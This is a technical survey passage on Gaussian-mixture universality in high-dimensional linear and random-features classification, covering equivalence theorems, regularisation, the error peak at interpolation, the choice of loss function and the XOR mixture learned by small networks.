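Matching means and covariances does not guarantee matching errors, as the examples of Saeed and Montanari showed for a single distribution. Dandi, Stephan and colleagues (2023), in *Universality laws for Gaussian mixtures in generalized linear models*, prove the corresponding guarantee for mixtures. They start from features in a fixed number of clusters, each with an arbitrary distribution. The surrogate replaces each cluster by a Gaussian with the same mean and covariance and keeps the labelling rule. The theorem has four assumptions:

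1. The loss is non-negative and Lipschitz, and the penalty is locally Lipschitz.
2. Training searches a bounded set of weight vectors. Along every direction in that set the features have bounded variance and tails no heavier than a Gaussian's, and the cluster means have bounded length.
3. The label is a function of a fixed number of projections of the features, independent noise and the cluster index. It is Lipschitz in the projections and the noise.
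4. Within each cluster, every weight vector in the set produces a score with nearly the same distribution as under the Gaussian replacement, and the discrepancy vanishes uniformly over the set.

Under these assumptions, the minimum of the training objective has the same limit for the real features and for the Gaussian mixture. The loss need not be convex, but the first assumption, as stated, allows the logistic loss and excludes the squared loss because its slope is unbounded.

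The result for the test error requires two more conditions. Like Hu and Lu, Dandi and colleagues add a small multiple s of the quantity of interest to the training objective and take the slope of the minimum at s = 0. The theorem therefore assumes that the limiting minimum is differentiable at s = 0 and that all minimisers of the training objective give the same value of the quantity.

Dandi and colleagues call the fourth assumption, a central limit theorem within each cluster, the crucial one, and suggest that the equivalence may hold without the other three. In Saeed and Montanari's terms, the fourth assumption requires the weight vectors searched during training to form a domain of Gaussianity within every cluster.

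The third assumption allows the label to depend on the cluster in any way at all. Earlier theorems for a single Gaussian computed the label from projections of x. That rules out the most natural classification task, because overlapping clusters can produce the same x with different labels. Dandi and colleagues adapt the interpolation of Saeed and Montanari by moving each sample from its real features x to a Gaussian vector g from the same cluster, along the path

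μ_c + cos(t)·(x − μ_c) + sin(t)·(g − μ_c).

The cluster index stays fixed along the path. If the label depends only on the cluster, the label stays fixed too, so we only have to compare the scores. Any group of clusters can share a label.

For random features, Dandi and colleagues prove the fourth assumption. They absorb the cluster mean into the activation, so for data from cluster c, neuron i applies the function σ(u + f_i·μ_c) to an input u with mean zero. Each neuron then has a slightly different activation, but Stein's method still applies because it treats the neurons one at a time. They absorb the covariance into the weights, replacing f_i by Σ_c^(1/2) f_i. These vectors remain nearly orthogonal and, after the activation is rescaled, have length close to 1.

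The result requires Gaussian first-layer weights and bounded cluster means and covariances. As in Saeed and Montanari's theorem, the activation must be smooth and have mean zero under a standard Gaussian, which excludes ReLU itself. The largest second-layer weight must also satisfy the same bound as in that theorem.

The rescaling makes total variance matter again. An odd activation has mean zero at every τ_c, but a smoothed ReLU with its mean subtracted has mean zero at only one. If the clusters differ in τ_c, the smoothed ReLU therefore gives some feature means a length of order √p, which violates the second assumption. For ReLU-like activations, the theorem is thus useful mainly when the clusters' total variances are nearly equal. Within these limits, it justifies the mixture surrogate that Refinetti and colleagues and Loureiro and colleagues had used without proof.

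### Random labels make the clusters irrelevant

The mixture surrogate has a separate mean and covariance for every cluster, so a larger system of equations determines its limiting errors. A single Gaussian is simpler and gives the same answer for some tasks. The results on when the two agree are for linear classifiers acting on d-dimensional data. For a classifier acting on p random features, n/p replaces δ = n/d.

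Gerace, Krzakala and colleagues (2022), in *Gaussian Universality of Perceptrons with Random Labels*, study labels that are fair coin flips, independent of the inputs. Every classifier then has a test error of 50%, so the quantity of interest is the training loss, which measures how well the model can fit pure noise. Bounds on the gap between training and test error also use this measure.

The cluster means provably drop out of the limiting training loss if the loss function is convex and treats the two labels symmetrically. Informally, this is because half of the samples in each cluster have label +1 and half have −1, so moving the cluster's scores to one side hurts one half at least as much as it helps the other. Keeping the weights orthogonal to all the cluster means therefore doesn't increase the limiting loss, and it uses up only a fixed number of the d available dimensions.

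If the clusters also share a covariance Σ, they are indistinguishable once their means no longer matter, and the training loss equals that of a single centred Gaussian with covariance Σ. As the penalty goes to zero, the loss no longer depends on Σ either, provided Σ has full rank and the minimiser is unique. This is because x can be written as Σ^(1/2)g, with g a standard Gaussian vector, so the score w·x equals (Σ^(1/2)w)·g. Without a penalty, minimising over w is the same as minimising over Σ^(1/2)w.

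For half the squared error with a vanishing penalty, the clusters may have any means and covariances. The limiting training loss is always

½·(1 − 1/δ) for δ > 1, and zero otherwise.

Gerace and colleagues derive this from the equations for the mixture, but a projection argument gives it more directly. Least squares fits the part of the label vector that lies in the d-dimensional space spanned by the columns of the data matrix. On average, a fraction d/n of the squared length of a random label vector lies in that space, whatever the space's orientation, and the rest is the training error. The argument requires only that the data matrix has full rank, so it also applies to data that are not a Gaussian mixture.

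The agreement is less obvious for other losses. Gerace and colleagues trained with the hinge loss, max(0, 1 − y·s), on image datasets passed through random or hand-designed features, and their training losses also matched the single-Gaussian curve. They found that the class covariances, which surely differ in the original images, look quite similar after the feature maps.

### Targets that ignore the clusters

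Pesce, Krzakala and colleagues (2023), in *Are Gaussian data all you need?*, replace random labels with a learnable target. The label depends on the input only through one projection u·x, possibly with noise. They derive formulas for both training and test errors using the replica method, a technique from statistical physics. They argue that existing proofs for mixtures extend to this setting, but don't write out the full proof.

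The cluster means again become irrelevant, now for both errors, when the target is uncorrelated with them. This requires u·μ_c → 0 for every cluster, plus a similar condition involving the covariances. A random direction u satisfies the first condition because its overlap with a fixed mean is of order 1/√d. The penalty must also be ridge, and the loss and target must be symmetric when the score and label both change sign, as they are for logistic loss and the label sign(u·x).

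Under these conditions, Pesce and colleagues show the following:

- If all clusters have the same covariance Σ, the training and test errors equal those for one centred Gaussian with covariance Σ.
- If the penalty also vanishes and the minimiser is unique, Σ can be replaced by the identity. The substitution from the random-label case turns the target direction u into Σ^(1/2)u, and on isotropic data only the length of that vector matters.
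- For least squares with a vanishing penalty, a linear target and label noise of variance Δ, the training error is (δ − 1)Δ/δ when δ > 1, even if the covariances differ.

The second result also determines the value of δ above which no hyperplane separates the training labels. For both the mixture and a single Gaussian, this threshold is 2 for random labels and rises identically as the labels become less noisy.

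The projection argument also explains the third result. Least squares fits the linear part u·x exactly, so the residual is the noise minus its projection onto a d-dimensional space. This leaves a fraction 1 − d/n of the variance Δ. Since the residual doesn't depend on u, the formula holds even when the target is aligned with the cluster means.

### Two ways to break the single-Gaussian result

Unequal covariances can change the test error even where they leave the training error alone. Take two equally likely clusters centred at zero, with variance 0.1 per coordinate in one and 1.9 in the other. Their overall covariance is the identity. For least squares with a linear target, a standard random-matrix calculation gives a test error of Δ(1 + g), where g solves

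average over clusters of τ_c²g/(1 + τ_c²g) = 1/δ.

With δ = 2, this gives 3.3Δ, compared with 2Δ for a single Gaussian with identity covariance. The training error is Δ/2 in both cases. The mixture does worse because half of its samples have small inputs and so provide little information about the weights.

With a non-zero penalty or another loss function, the training loss can also differ. Gerace and colleagues built two zero-mean clusters with most of their variance in different blocks of coordinates, and labelled the points at random. The training losses for squared and hinge loss differed slightly from the single-Gaussian prediction. The small size of these gaps may help explain why image data appear to follow the single-Gaussian theory.

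A target aligned with the cluster means is the other way to break the result, and it does so even when the covariances are equal. Pesce and colleagues solve the case of two clusters at ±μ with identity covariance, ridge regression and a linear target u·x plus noise. Let κ be the factor by which the penalty shrinks the fitted weights in a typical direction. If u has length 1, both errors equal those for a centred Gaussian with identity covariance, multiplied by 1 − (u·μ)²A, where

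A = (1 − κ)²·(‖μ‖²κ² + 2κ − 1) / [ (Δ + (1 − κ)²)·(1 + ‖μ‖²κ)² ].

The simulations use δ = 1.2 and λ = 0.7, which give κ = 0.5. For ‖μ‖ = 1, no noise and u pointing along μ, the formula gives A = 0.11, so both errors are 11% lower than the Gaussian prediction. With a heavier penalty, A becomes negative and the errors are higher than that prediction. If δ > 1, κ tends to 1 as the penalty goes to zero, and the correction disappears.

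The comparison Gaussian in this example has covariance I, but the mixture's overall covariance is I + μμᵀ. A single Gaussian with that overall covariance would give the correct errors here, because ridge regression with a linear target depends on the two-cluster structure only through second moments. This fails for binary labels. If y is the sign of u·x, with u the unit vector along μ and ‖μ‖ = 2, the average of y·(u·x) is 2.02 for the mixture and 1.78 for a Gaussian with the same overall covariance. Pesce and colleagues also find a clear gap in logistic regression on binary labels, where they again compare with the Gaussian that ignores the means.

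### Labels that name the cluster

When the label identifies the cluster an input comes from, it is tied to the cluster means as closely as possible. Suppose the two clusters have means ±μ, labels ±1 and identity covariance. With unlimited data, the best linear function of the inputs predicts the label with a mean squared error of 1/(1 + ‖μ‖²), which is 0.2 for ‖μ‖ = 2.

If we replace the mixture with a single Gaussian that has the same overall mean and covariance, no rule for assigning ±1 labels can bring the squared error down to 0.2. Every linear score is then a centred Gaussian, so the scores don't fall into two groups along any direction. The ±1 label that best fits a score is its sign, and even with that label the squared error is at least 1 − 2/π ≈ 0.36, as before.

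At ‖μ‖ = 1 the clusters overlap more and the discrepancy is smaller. If the labels on the single Gaussian follow the true probability of each cluster given x, the squared error is 0.54, compared with 0.50 for the mixture. Random features do not remove this discrepancy, because they transform the means linearly and add noise. A surrogate for this task must keep a separate mean for each cluster, and separate covariances and Hermite coefficients where the clusters differ in shape or total variance.

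## What classification error do the surrogates predict?

If the features of a cluster are jointly Gaussian, any weighted sum of them is Gaussian too, and so is the score of a new input from that cluster. Let ν_c and Ω_c be the mean and covariance of the features in cluster c. The score then has mean and variance

m_c = w·ν_c/√p and V_c = wᵀΩ_c w/p.

The classifier misclassifies an input with label +1 when its score is negative, which happens with probability Q(m_c/√V_c). If cluster c has label y_c = ±1, the overall error is

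Σ_c ρ_c Q(y_c m_c/√V_c).

Multiplying the weights w by a positive constant does not change the error, so the error depends only on their direction. The only difficult step is finding m_c and V_c for trained weights.

The formula needs a Gaussian score, which a network with only a few neurons doesn't have. For their four-neuron networks, Refinetti and colleagues instead use the inputs to the neurons. These inputs are jointly Gaussian within each cluster, so their means and covariances, together with the second-layer weights, determine the error.

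### The averaging classifier on random features

The simplest trained weights are the average of the label-weighted features, which ridge regression approaches (up to scale) as λ → ∞. Take two equally likely clusters with labels ±1, feature means ±ν and a shared feature covariance Ω. The average over n samples equals ν plus Gaussian noise with covariance Ω/n. The resulting error is

Q( ‖ν‖² / √(νᵀΩν + tr(Ω²)/n) ).

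The first term under the root is the new input's variation along ν. The second comes from the noise in the weights, which picks up the new input's variation in every other direction.

For raw inputs with means ±μ and identity covariance, ν = μ and tr(Ω²) = d, which gives the earlier formula Q(‖μ‖²/√(‖μ‖² + 1/δ)).

Random features have to be centred first, by subtracting h_0. Otherwise a chance imbalance between the two labels, of relative size 1/√n, leaves a multiple of the all-ones vector in the weights. Every new feature vector also contains h_0 times the all-ones vector, so all scores shift by the same amount, of order √p, which is much larger than the signal.

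After centring and division by h_1, the surrogate features are Fx + √r·z, with r = h*²/h_1² as before. Their means are ±Fμ and their covariance is FFᵀ + rI. For a random F with rows of length 1, the quantities needed are

- ‖Fμ‖² = ψ‖μ‖²;
- ‖FᵀFμ‖² = ψ(ψ + 1)‖μ‖²;
- tr(FFᵀ) = p and tr((FFᵀ)²) = p(ψ + 1).

Inserting them gives νᵀΩν = ψ(ψ + 1 + r)‖μ‖² and tr(Ω²)/n = (ψ/δ)(ψ + (1 + r)²). Dividing numerator and denominator by ψ, the error is Q(‖μ‖²/√V) with

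V = ‖μ‖²·(1 + (1 + r)/ψ) + (1/δ)·(1 + (1 + r)²/ψ).

Without the terms in 1/ψ, this is the formula for raw inputs. A finite hidden layer adds those terms, which have two causes. The first is that a layer of finite width doesn't preserve directions exactly. Sending μ through F and back through Fᵀ returns ψμ plus a random error of squared length ψ‖μ‖². This distortion produces the 1 in (1 + r) and would remain even if the activation were linear.

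The other cause is the activation noise. In the first bracket, r/ψ is the noise in the new input's features. The second bracket contains (1 + r)² = 1 + 2r + r². One of the two r terms comes from activation noise in the training features, which tilts the weights. The other comes from activation noise in the new input, which affects the output through the sampling error in the weights. The r² term is the product of the two noises.

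For ReLU with ‖μ‖ = δ = ψ = 1, V is 1 + 1.36 + 1 + 1.86 = 5.22, and the error is 33.1%.

| Width | ReLU, δ = 1 | tanh, δ = 1 | ReLU, unlimited data | tanh, unlimited data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| p = d | 33.1% | 31.3% | 25.8% | 24.4% |
| p = 4d | 27.5% | 26.6% | 19.4% | 18.7% |
| p/d → ∞ | 24.0% | 24.0% | 15.9% | 15.9% |

Activation matters less here than width because distortion accounts for most of the loss. As with a single Gaussian, widening the random layer only reduces the error to that of the same classifier on the raw inputs.

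### When samples have unequal influence

Averaging gives every training sample the same weight. Other training methods don't, and this turns out to be the main difference between them. Consider a linear classifier on two balanced clusters at ±μ with identity covariance and a loss ℓ(v) that depends on the margin v = y·(w·x). Setting the derivative of the training objective to zero gives

λw = (1/n) Σ_i c_i y_i x_i, with c_i = −ℓ′(v_i).

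The weights are again an average of label-weighted inputs, but sample i now has influence c_i. For squared loss c = 1 − v, and for logistic loss c = 1/(1 + exp(v)), so samples that the classifier already fits comfortably have little influence, or negative influence under squared loss.

The difficulty is that c_i depends on w, which depends on x_i. The leave-one-out argument from Hu and Lu's proof resolves it. Under weights trained without the sample, its margin v₀ is Gaussian with some mean m and variance q. Retraining with the sample included moves the margin to v = v₀ + γc, where γ has the same meaning as in that proof. Now let c̄ be the average of c over the distribution of v₀, let c₂ be the average of c², and let g be the average rate at which c falls as v₀ rises. Mai and Liao prove that the trained weights behave like

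(c̄·μ + noise of squared length c₂/δ) / (λ + g).

The g in the denominator arises because samples that already agree with w have less influence, which subtracts a multiple of w from the average. The mean and variance of the margin on a new input follow:

m = c̄‖μ‖²/(λ + g), q = (c̄²‖μ‖² + c₂/δ)/(λ + g)², γ = 1/(δ(λ + g)).

These are fixed-point equations because c̄, c₂ and g are averages that depend on m, q and γ. A computer solves them by guessing m, q and γ, calculating the averages as one-dimensional integrals, updating the guess and repeating until the values stop changing. This reduces the number of unknowns from the d weights of the original problem to three.

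Substituting m and q into Q(m/√q) gives

error = Q( ‖μ‖² / √(‖μ‖² + R/δ) ), with R = c₂/c̄².

R is the mean squared influence of the samples divided by the square of their mean influence. It is at least 1, and it equals 1 only if all samples have the same influence. Unequal influence has the same effect as dividing the size of the training set by R.

### General losses, penalties and covariances

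Loureiro and colleagues extend this scheme to any finite number K of clusters, each with its own covariance, and to general convex losses and penalties. The classifier produces K scores, one per class, and predicts the class with the largest score. For each cluster, the equations have three unknowns that describe the scores: their means, their covariance matrix, and a matrix that corresponds to γ. Three more unknowns describe how that cluster's samples influence the weights, and correspond to c̄, c₂ and g. The equations also include an unknown bias for each class.

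The solution alternates between two steps. The first uses the distribution of the scores and the loss to find how far retraining moves each score, which gives the influences. The second combines these influences with the penalty to find the distribution of the weights, and from it the distribution of the scores. For a ridge penalty and covariances that share their eigenvectors, the second step reduces to averages over the eigenvalues and the components of the cluster means along the eigenvectors.

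The test error then uses the Gaussian scores before retraining, and the training error uses the scores after it.

Loureiro and colleagues compare lasso and ridge penalties on two clusters whose means differ in only a tenth of the coordinates. The lasso penalty, which sums the absolute values of the weights and sets many of them to zero, gives clearly better classification than ridge when the informative coordinates are no noisier than the rest. When they are noisier, the two perform similarly. Where lasso classifies better, its training loss is higher than ridge's, so choosing the penalty with the lower training loss would give the worse classifier.

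### Which derivations are proofs?

Physicists first derived equations of this kind with the replica method, which is not rigorous. Finding the minimum loss over random data requires averaging the logarithm of a random quantity, which is hard. The method instead averages the k-th power of that quantity, which describes k copies of the model trained on the same data. It then extends the formula from whole numbers k to k = 0, but no general theorem justifies this step.

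*The role of regularization in classification of high-dimensional noisy Gaussian mixture* (Mignacco, Krzakala and colleagues, 2020) proves the equations for convex losses with a ridge penalty when the two clusters have the same isotropic covariance. The proof rewrites training as a minimum over the weights and a maximum over one auxiliary variable per sample. The random data matrix then appears only in a product with the weight vector and the vector of auxiliary variables. Gordon's comparison inequality replaces the matrix with two independent random vectors, and the simpler problem reduces to an optimisation over a few numbers. Convexity ensures that both problems have the same limiting minimum.

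No one has extended this min-max comparison to all the cases that Loureiro and colleagues cover. With a cross-entropy loss (the logistic loss for several classes), the rows of the weight matrix interact, so they can't be treated separately. When the covariances differ, no single quantity captures how the weights correlate with the data. Loureiro and colleagues instead use approximate message passing, a family of iterative algorithms whose iterates have a known distribution at every step in the high-dimensional limit. They construct an iteration whose fixed point satisfies the optimality condition of the training problem and use convexity to show that it converges there. The trained weights therefore have the same distribution as the final iterate.

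The proof assumes that the fixed-point equations have exactly one solution and that the training objective has some strict convexity. The replica method gives the same equations in the proof's setting, as it does in the simpler setting of Mignacco and colleagues. Mai and Liao give a third proof, using a leave-one-out argument, for smooth convex losses and two clusters that share any well-behaved covariance.

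These theorems all concern linear classifiers on data drawn from an exact Gaussian mixture. Applying them to a hidden layer also requires the mixture equivalence theorem of Dandi and colleagues, which, as stated, excludes both squared loss and ReLU. The random-features numbers in this section for those two choices are therefore predictions of the surrogate that lack a complete proof.

### The error peak at interpolation

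For squared loss the fixed-point equations can be solved by hand. Let κ again be the factor by which the penalty shrinks the fitted weights in a typical direction. It runs from 0 for an infinite penalty up to the smaller of 1 and δ for a vanishing one, and it is tied to λ by λ = (1 − κ)(1 − κ/δ)/κ. The error of ridge regression on two balanced clusters with identity covariance is

Q( √(1 − κ²/δ) · ‖μ‖² / √(‖μ‖² + 1/δ) ).

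The second factor is the same as for the averaging classifier, and the square root in front accounts for the loss from unequal influence. When the penalty vanishes at δ = 1 (one sample per dimension), this square root is zero and the error is 50%, even though averaging the same samples gives an error of 24%.

The peak occurs where the classifier can only just interpolate, meaning fit every training label exactly. When n < d, many weight vectors interpolate, and ridge with a vanishing penalty selects the shortest. As n approaches d, the only remaining solution is very long and mostly fits noise. When n is slightly above d, the optimality condition Σ_i c_i y_i x_i = 0 imposes d constraints on the n influences. This leaves n − d degrees of freedom, too few for the influences to be nearly equal, so R diverges.

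Logistic loss behaves differently because it needs only correct signs, not exact labels. If some hyperplane separates the training classes, the logistic classifier tends, as λ → 0, to the maximum-margin classifier, which keeps the nearest training points as far from the boundary as possible. Mignacco and colleagues give the number of samples per dimension up to which separation is possible. For balanced clusters it is

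δ* = max over t of (1 − t²) / E[max(0, −t‖μ‖ − z)²],

where z is a standard Gaussian and t, between 0 and 1, is the cosine of the angle between the weights and μ. The denominator measures how far samples fall on the wrong side of a boundary with that angle. For ‖μ‖ = 0 the formula gives 2, the known threshold for random labels. It gives 3.70 for ‖μ‖ = 1 and about 21 for ‖μ‖ = 2, because well-separated clusters stay separable for longer.

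The same condition, with a positive margin required instead of zero, determines the maximum-margin classifier and its error. The table compares this classifier with the other two for ‖μ‖ = 1.

| Samples per dimension δ | Squared loss, λ → 0 | Logistic loss, λ → 0 | Averaging (λ → ∞) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 34.2% | 32.0% | 28.2% |
| 1 | 50.0% | 29.8% | 24.0% |
| 2 | 28.2% | 28.2% | 20.7% |
| 3.7 | 22.4% | 27.0% | 18.7% |

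With squared loss, doubling the data from δ = 0.5 to δ = 1 makes the classifier much worse. With logistic loss, the error has no comparable spike at δ = 1. It falls very slowly up to the separability threshold, where Loureiro and colleagues find a cusp in the curve. Their simulations and those of Mignacco and colleagues, all with d = 1000, closely follow the predicted curves.

On random features, the squared-loss peak moves to n = p, because the classifier now fits p weights. Least squares without a penalty gives the same predictions after any invertible linear change of features, so the error depends only on the number of samples per feature, n/p, and the distance between the clusters relative to their spread. For the surrogate features, the square of this distance shrinks from ‖μ‖² to ‖μ‖²(1 − rM), where rM is the lost fraction of variance calculated earlier for a single Gaussian. The error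 formula for raw inputs still applies, with n/p as the number of samples per feature and ‖μ‖²(1 − rM) as the squared distance. When the hidden layer has as many neurons as there are training samples, the classifier is therefore wrong 50% of the time, whatever the activation.

### How much regularisation is best?

Even a small penalty removes most of the peak. At δ = 1 and ‖μ‖ = 1, the ridge formula gives an error of 38% for λ = 0.01 and 31% for λ = 0.1, and the error falls towards 24% as λ grows. The error is lowest as λ → ∞ because the weights, and therefore all margins, shrink towards zero. All samples then have the same influence, −ℓ′(0), and R reaches its minimum of 1. This holds for every smooth convex loss with ℓ′(0) < 0, so ridge and logistic training give the same classifier in this limit.

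Mignacco and colleagues calculate the Bayes-optimal error, the lowest that any method can achieve if it must learn the centres from the n samples. For balanced clusters with identity covariance, the averaging classifier attains this error exactly. The oracle's error is lower only because the oracle already knows the centres.

This result depends on the symmetry of the problem. Suppose only 20% of the samples come from the first cluster, and training also fits a bias b, a constant added to the score. As λ → ∞, the weights vanish but the bias doesn't, so the classifier assigns everything to the larger cluster and errs 20% of the time. Mignacco and colleagues find that in this case no penalty, finite or infinite, achieves the Bayes-optimal error with the losses they study. Averaging still achieves it if the bias is set separately to (q/2m)·log(ρ/(1 − ρ)), where ρ is the share of samples in the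 cluster labelled +1. With ‖μ‖ = δ = 1, the Bayes-optimal error in this example is 15.8%.

Even in the balanced case, finite-sample results can differ from the asymptotic theory. *The Role of Pseudo-labels in Self-training Linear Classifiers on High-dimensional Gaussian Mixture* (2022) reports significant deviations in experiments at very large λ. A fitted bias would be enough to cause them. Chance imbalance between the labels makes the bias about 1/√n in size, while the scores shrink like 1/λ, so when λ is well above √n, the bias determines most predictions. In practice, a moderately large penalty is safer than the theoretical optimum.

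Unequal covariances also make the best penalty finite. Loureiro and colleagues apply ridge regression to two balanced clusters with variances 0.1 and 0.01 per coordinate, and find that the best λ depends on δ. Giving every sample equal influence is best only if all samples are equally noisy, and here the samples from the tight cluster locate the centres much more precisely.

A shared covariance C that is not a multiple of the identity has a similar effect for another reason. The best direction for the weights is then C⁻¹μ. Mai and Liao show that weights trained without a penalty point in this direction on average, whatever the loss, but that R is large. A heavy penalty lowers R but turns the average direction towards μ. Since μ and C⁻¹μ point in the same direction only if μ is an eigenvector of C, the best λ in general balances a lower R against a less accurate average direction.

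Random features are a case of this kind, because Fμ is not an eigenvector of FFᵀ + rI. With ReLU, p = d, ‖μ‖ = 1 and unlimited data, the best linear classifier on the surrogate features has an error of 22.9%, compared with 25.8% for averaging. With one sample per dimension, the gain over averaging nearly disappears because noise in the weights dominates. Mai and Liao's ridge formula gives an error of 32.8% at the best penalty, compared with 33.1% for averaging.

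The imbalance can be strong enough that no penalty is best. Wang and Thrampoulidis (2020), in *Binary Classification of Gaussian Mixtures*, study linear classifiers with more dimensions than samples. They find that large penalties work best when no eigenvalue of the covariance stands out, but an interpolating classifier can have lower error when one eigenvalue is much larger than the rest. Averaging does poorly in that case because, in the averaging formula, an eigenvalue Λ adds Λ²/n to the variance of the score. Noise from a single direction with Λ far above √n can therefore outweigh the signal.

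### When squared loss is the best choice

Mai and Liao's result that squared loss is optimal on these mixtures has a short geometric explanation when there is no penalty. In that case, for any shared covariance C, the formula with R gives the error if μᵀC⁻¹μ replaces ‖μ‖², and the loss affects the error only through R.

The n influences form a vector c. Up to vanishing errors, R equals 1/cos²(φ), where φ is the angle between c and the all-ones vector, so the best loss minimizes this angle. The condition Σ_i c_i y_i x_i = 0 confines c to a subspace of dimension n − d, which depends on the data but not on the loss. For squared loss, c is the vector of residuals 1 − v_i, which is the projection of the all-ones vector onto that subspace. This projection makes the smallest angle with the all-ones vector of any vector in the subspace, so no other loss can have a smaller R.

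The argument applies only when a minimiser exists. Below the separability threshold, logistic loss without a penalty has no minimiser, so the theorem does not cover its λ → 0 limit. This limit can therefore have a lower error than unpenalised squared loss, as it does at δ = 1 in the table. Above about δ = 2, squared loss has the lower error. At δ = 3.7, its error is 22.4%, compared with 27.0% for logistic loss.

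With a penalty, a fair comparison must tune λ separately for each loss, because the same λ changes the direction of the weights by different amounts for different losses. Mai and Liao show that squared loss has the lowest error among classifiers with the same average direction, and that varying λ lets it reach at least as wide a range of directions as any other loss. A tuned ridge classifier is therefore never worse than a tuned logistic one. With identity covariance, the two have the same error because both reach the averaging classifier.

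This advantage of squared loss depends on the labels naming Gaussian clusters. *Generalization error in high-dimensional perceptrons* (2020) studies a single Gaussian cloud in which each point x is labelled by the sign of a projection of x. There the error of unpenalised squared loss falls only like 1/√δ, while logistic and hinge loss achieve 1/δ, and logistic loss with a tuned penalty comes extremely close to the Bayes-optimal error. *The Breakdown of Gaussian Universality in Classification of High-dimensional Linear Factor Mixtures* (Mai and Liao, 2025) shows that squared loss can also lose its advantage when the labels name non-Gaussian clusters.

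## Why do random features fail on mixtures that a small trained network can classify?

Widening a random layer brings it closer to a linear classifier on the raw inputs. This does not help with the four-cluster mixture of Refinetti and colleagues. The cluster centres form a square in two of the d dimensions, and opposite corners share a label, a pattern called XOR after the logical function "exclusive or".

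The cluster centres are ±u for label +1 and ±v for label −1, where u and v are perpendicular unit vectors. The clusters are equally likely and each has covariance τ²I, so there is noise in all d dimensions.

The oracle assigns label +1 when |u·x| is larger than |v·x|. This happens exactly when (u+v)·x and (u−v)·x have the same sign. Each of these two independent projections has the wrong sign with probability q = Q(1/(√2·τ)), and the oracle errs when exactly one of them does. Its error is therefore

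2q(1 − q) = ½·(1 − erf(1/(2τ))²),

where erf(t) = 1 − 2Q(√2·t) is the error function. For τ² = 0.1, q is 1.3% and the oracle error is 2.5%. For τ = 1, q is 24% and the oracle error is 36%.

### The surrogate predicts chance

At this separation, the average feature vector that a random layer produces for each cluster depends linearly on the cluster mean, so the four averages are h_0·1 ± (h_1/τ)Fu and h_0·1 ± (h_1/τ)Fv. The +1 and −1 classes therefore have the same average feature vector, h_0·1, and the average of y·s(x) is zero for any second-layer weights, with or without a bias.

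For any choice of weights, the label y times the random-feature model's score s averages to zero. By Jensen's inequality, the average of any convex loss ℓ(y·s), including squared and logistic loss, is then at least ℓ(0), which is the loss when all weights are zero. Training therefore gives no useful weights even with unlimited data, and when the number of samples n is proportional to the dimension d, it mostly fits noise.

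A linear rule could do better than chance here. A boundary that cuts off one corner classifies three of the four clusters correctly, so its error is about 25% when the noise is small, but minimising a convex loss doesn't lead to this rule.

Kernel methods fail for the same reason. A kernel method compares inputs through a fixed similarity function, and a random-features network approaches a kernel method as its width grows. Refinetti and colleagues point out that when the centres are close, smooth kernels are effectively linear too. These include the neural tangent kernel, which describes networks whose weights barely move during training.

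### Four neurons are enough

A small network can represent the oracle's rule exactly. Take four ReLU neurons with weight vectors u, −u, v and −v, and second-layer weights 1, 1, −1 and −1. Since σ(z) + σ(−z) = |z| for ReLU, the score is

s(x) = |u·x| − |v·x|.

The question is whether training finds such weights. The network of Refinetti and colleagues has a fixed number of neurons, so we can drop the factor 1/√p and write s(x) = Σ_i w_i σ(f_i·x). They train on the squared error, so each new sample, with error Δ = s(x) − y, changes the weights as follows:

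f_i ← f_i − (η/d)·w_i Δ σ′(f_i·x)·x,

w_i ← w_i − (η/d)·Δ σ(f_i·x).

Each first-layer neuron has d weights, but the network's error depends only on the second-layer weights and on the means and covariances of the neurons' inputs in each cluster. In cluster c, neuron i's input has mean M_ic = f_i·μ_c, and the inputs of neurons i and j have covariance τ²G_ij, where G_ij = f_i·f_j.

One update changes each of these numbers by about 1/d. Over d updates the changes add up to order one, while their random parts largely cancel. If t = n/d plays the role of time, M, G and w follow ordinary differential equations as d grows:

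dM_ic/dt = −η w_i ⟨Δ σ′(f_i·x)·(μ_c·x)⟩,

dG_ij/dt = −η w_i ⟨Δ σ′(f_i·x)·(f_j·x)⟩ − η w_j ⟨Δ σ′(f_j·x)·(f_i·x)⟩ + η²τ² w_i w_j ⟨Δ² σ′(f_i·x) σ′(f_j·x)⟩,

dw_i/dt = −η ⟨Δ σ(f_i·x)⟩.

Angle brackets denote averages over the mixture. Each average involves only a few Gaussian variables, and their means and covariances depend only on M, G and the fixed overlaps between the centres. The equations therefore form a closed system, which a computer can solve without simulating d-dimensional data.

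The η² term comes from noise. Each update adds a random vector to f_i, mostly in directions unrelated to the centres. Its squared length is of order 1/d, so after d updates the accumulated noise is of order one. Gradient descent with infinitely small steps would not have this term.

When the shared covariance is not a multiple of the identity, Refinetti and colleagues track the overlaps separately for each eigenvalue. A four-neuron network on the XOR mixture requires 26 equations. To find where training ends, they use the symmetry of the square to reduce the unknowns to four: two angles between weight vectors and centres, and two lengths.

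### Theory against simulation

In a single run with eight neurons and d = 1000, the squared error and misclassification error stayed close to the equations' solution. The equations also matched three-neuron networks on two other mixtures. One had random centres and a random shared covariance, with d = 800. The other had Gaussian clusters with the class means and average covariance of Fashion-MNIST, a dataset of clothing images.

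For the XOR mixture, the predicted long-run error is close to the oracle's at every noise level that Refinetti and colleagues plot. In this setting, a penalty on the weights only increased the squared error.

The predicted long-run error is the limit t → ∞, taken after d → ∞. In the eight-neuron run, with d = 1000, the weight vectors were best aligned with the centres after about 300 samples per dimension. That is 300,000 samples in total, not far below d² = 1,000,000. The trained network's advantage is mainly in how the number of samples it needs grows with d. The analysis also uses each sample only once, so it does not describe repeated passes over a fixed training set.

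### How a neuron chooses a centre

The equations also explain how the neurons spread over the centres. Consider a ReLU neuron with a weight vector of length 1, early in training, when the second-layer weights are small and Δ is close to −y. Expanding the first equation for a small overlap M = f_i·u gives

dM/dt ≈ η w_i M / (2√(2π)·τ).

The overlap with v follows the same equation with a minus sign. If w_i is positive, the overlap with u therefore grows exponentially while the overlap with v shrinks, and the neuron moves towards u or −u, depending on the initial sign of its overlap with u. If w_i is negative, the neuron moves towards v or −v instead.

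The growth rate is proportional to M, so a neuron that starts with no overlap never acquires one under these equations. Random initial weights have overlaps of about 1/√d, which vanish in the limit d → ∞. Refinetti and colleagues therefore use a warm start, in which the initial overlaps are small but non-zero. An overlap that grows exponentially from 1/√d reaches order one in a time of order log d. From a random start, the network should therefore need about d·log d samples, slightly more than the order d samples of the proportional limit.

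This estimate is consistent with Glasgow's theorem for a related problem, which shows that stochastic gradient descent can learn XOR from a number of samples proportional to d, up to logarithmic factors. *Neuron Block Dynamics for XOR Classification with Zero-Margin* (2026) points out that this theorem assumes Boolean inputs, not Gaussian ones, and that another analysis, of an XOR Gaussian mixture, required the separation between clusters to grow with d.

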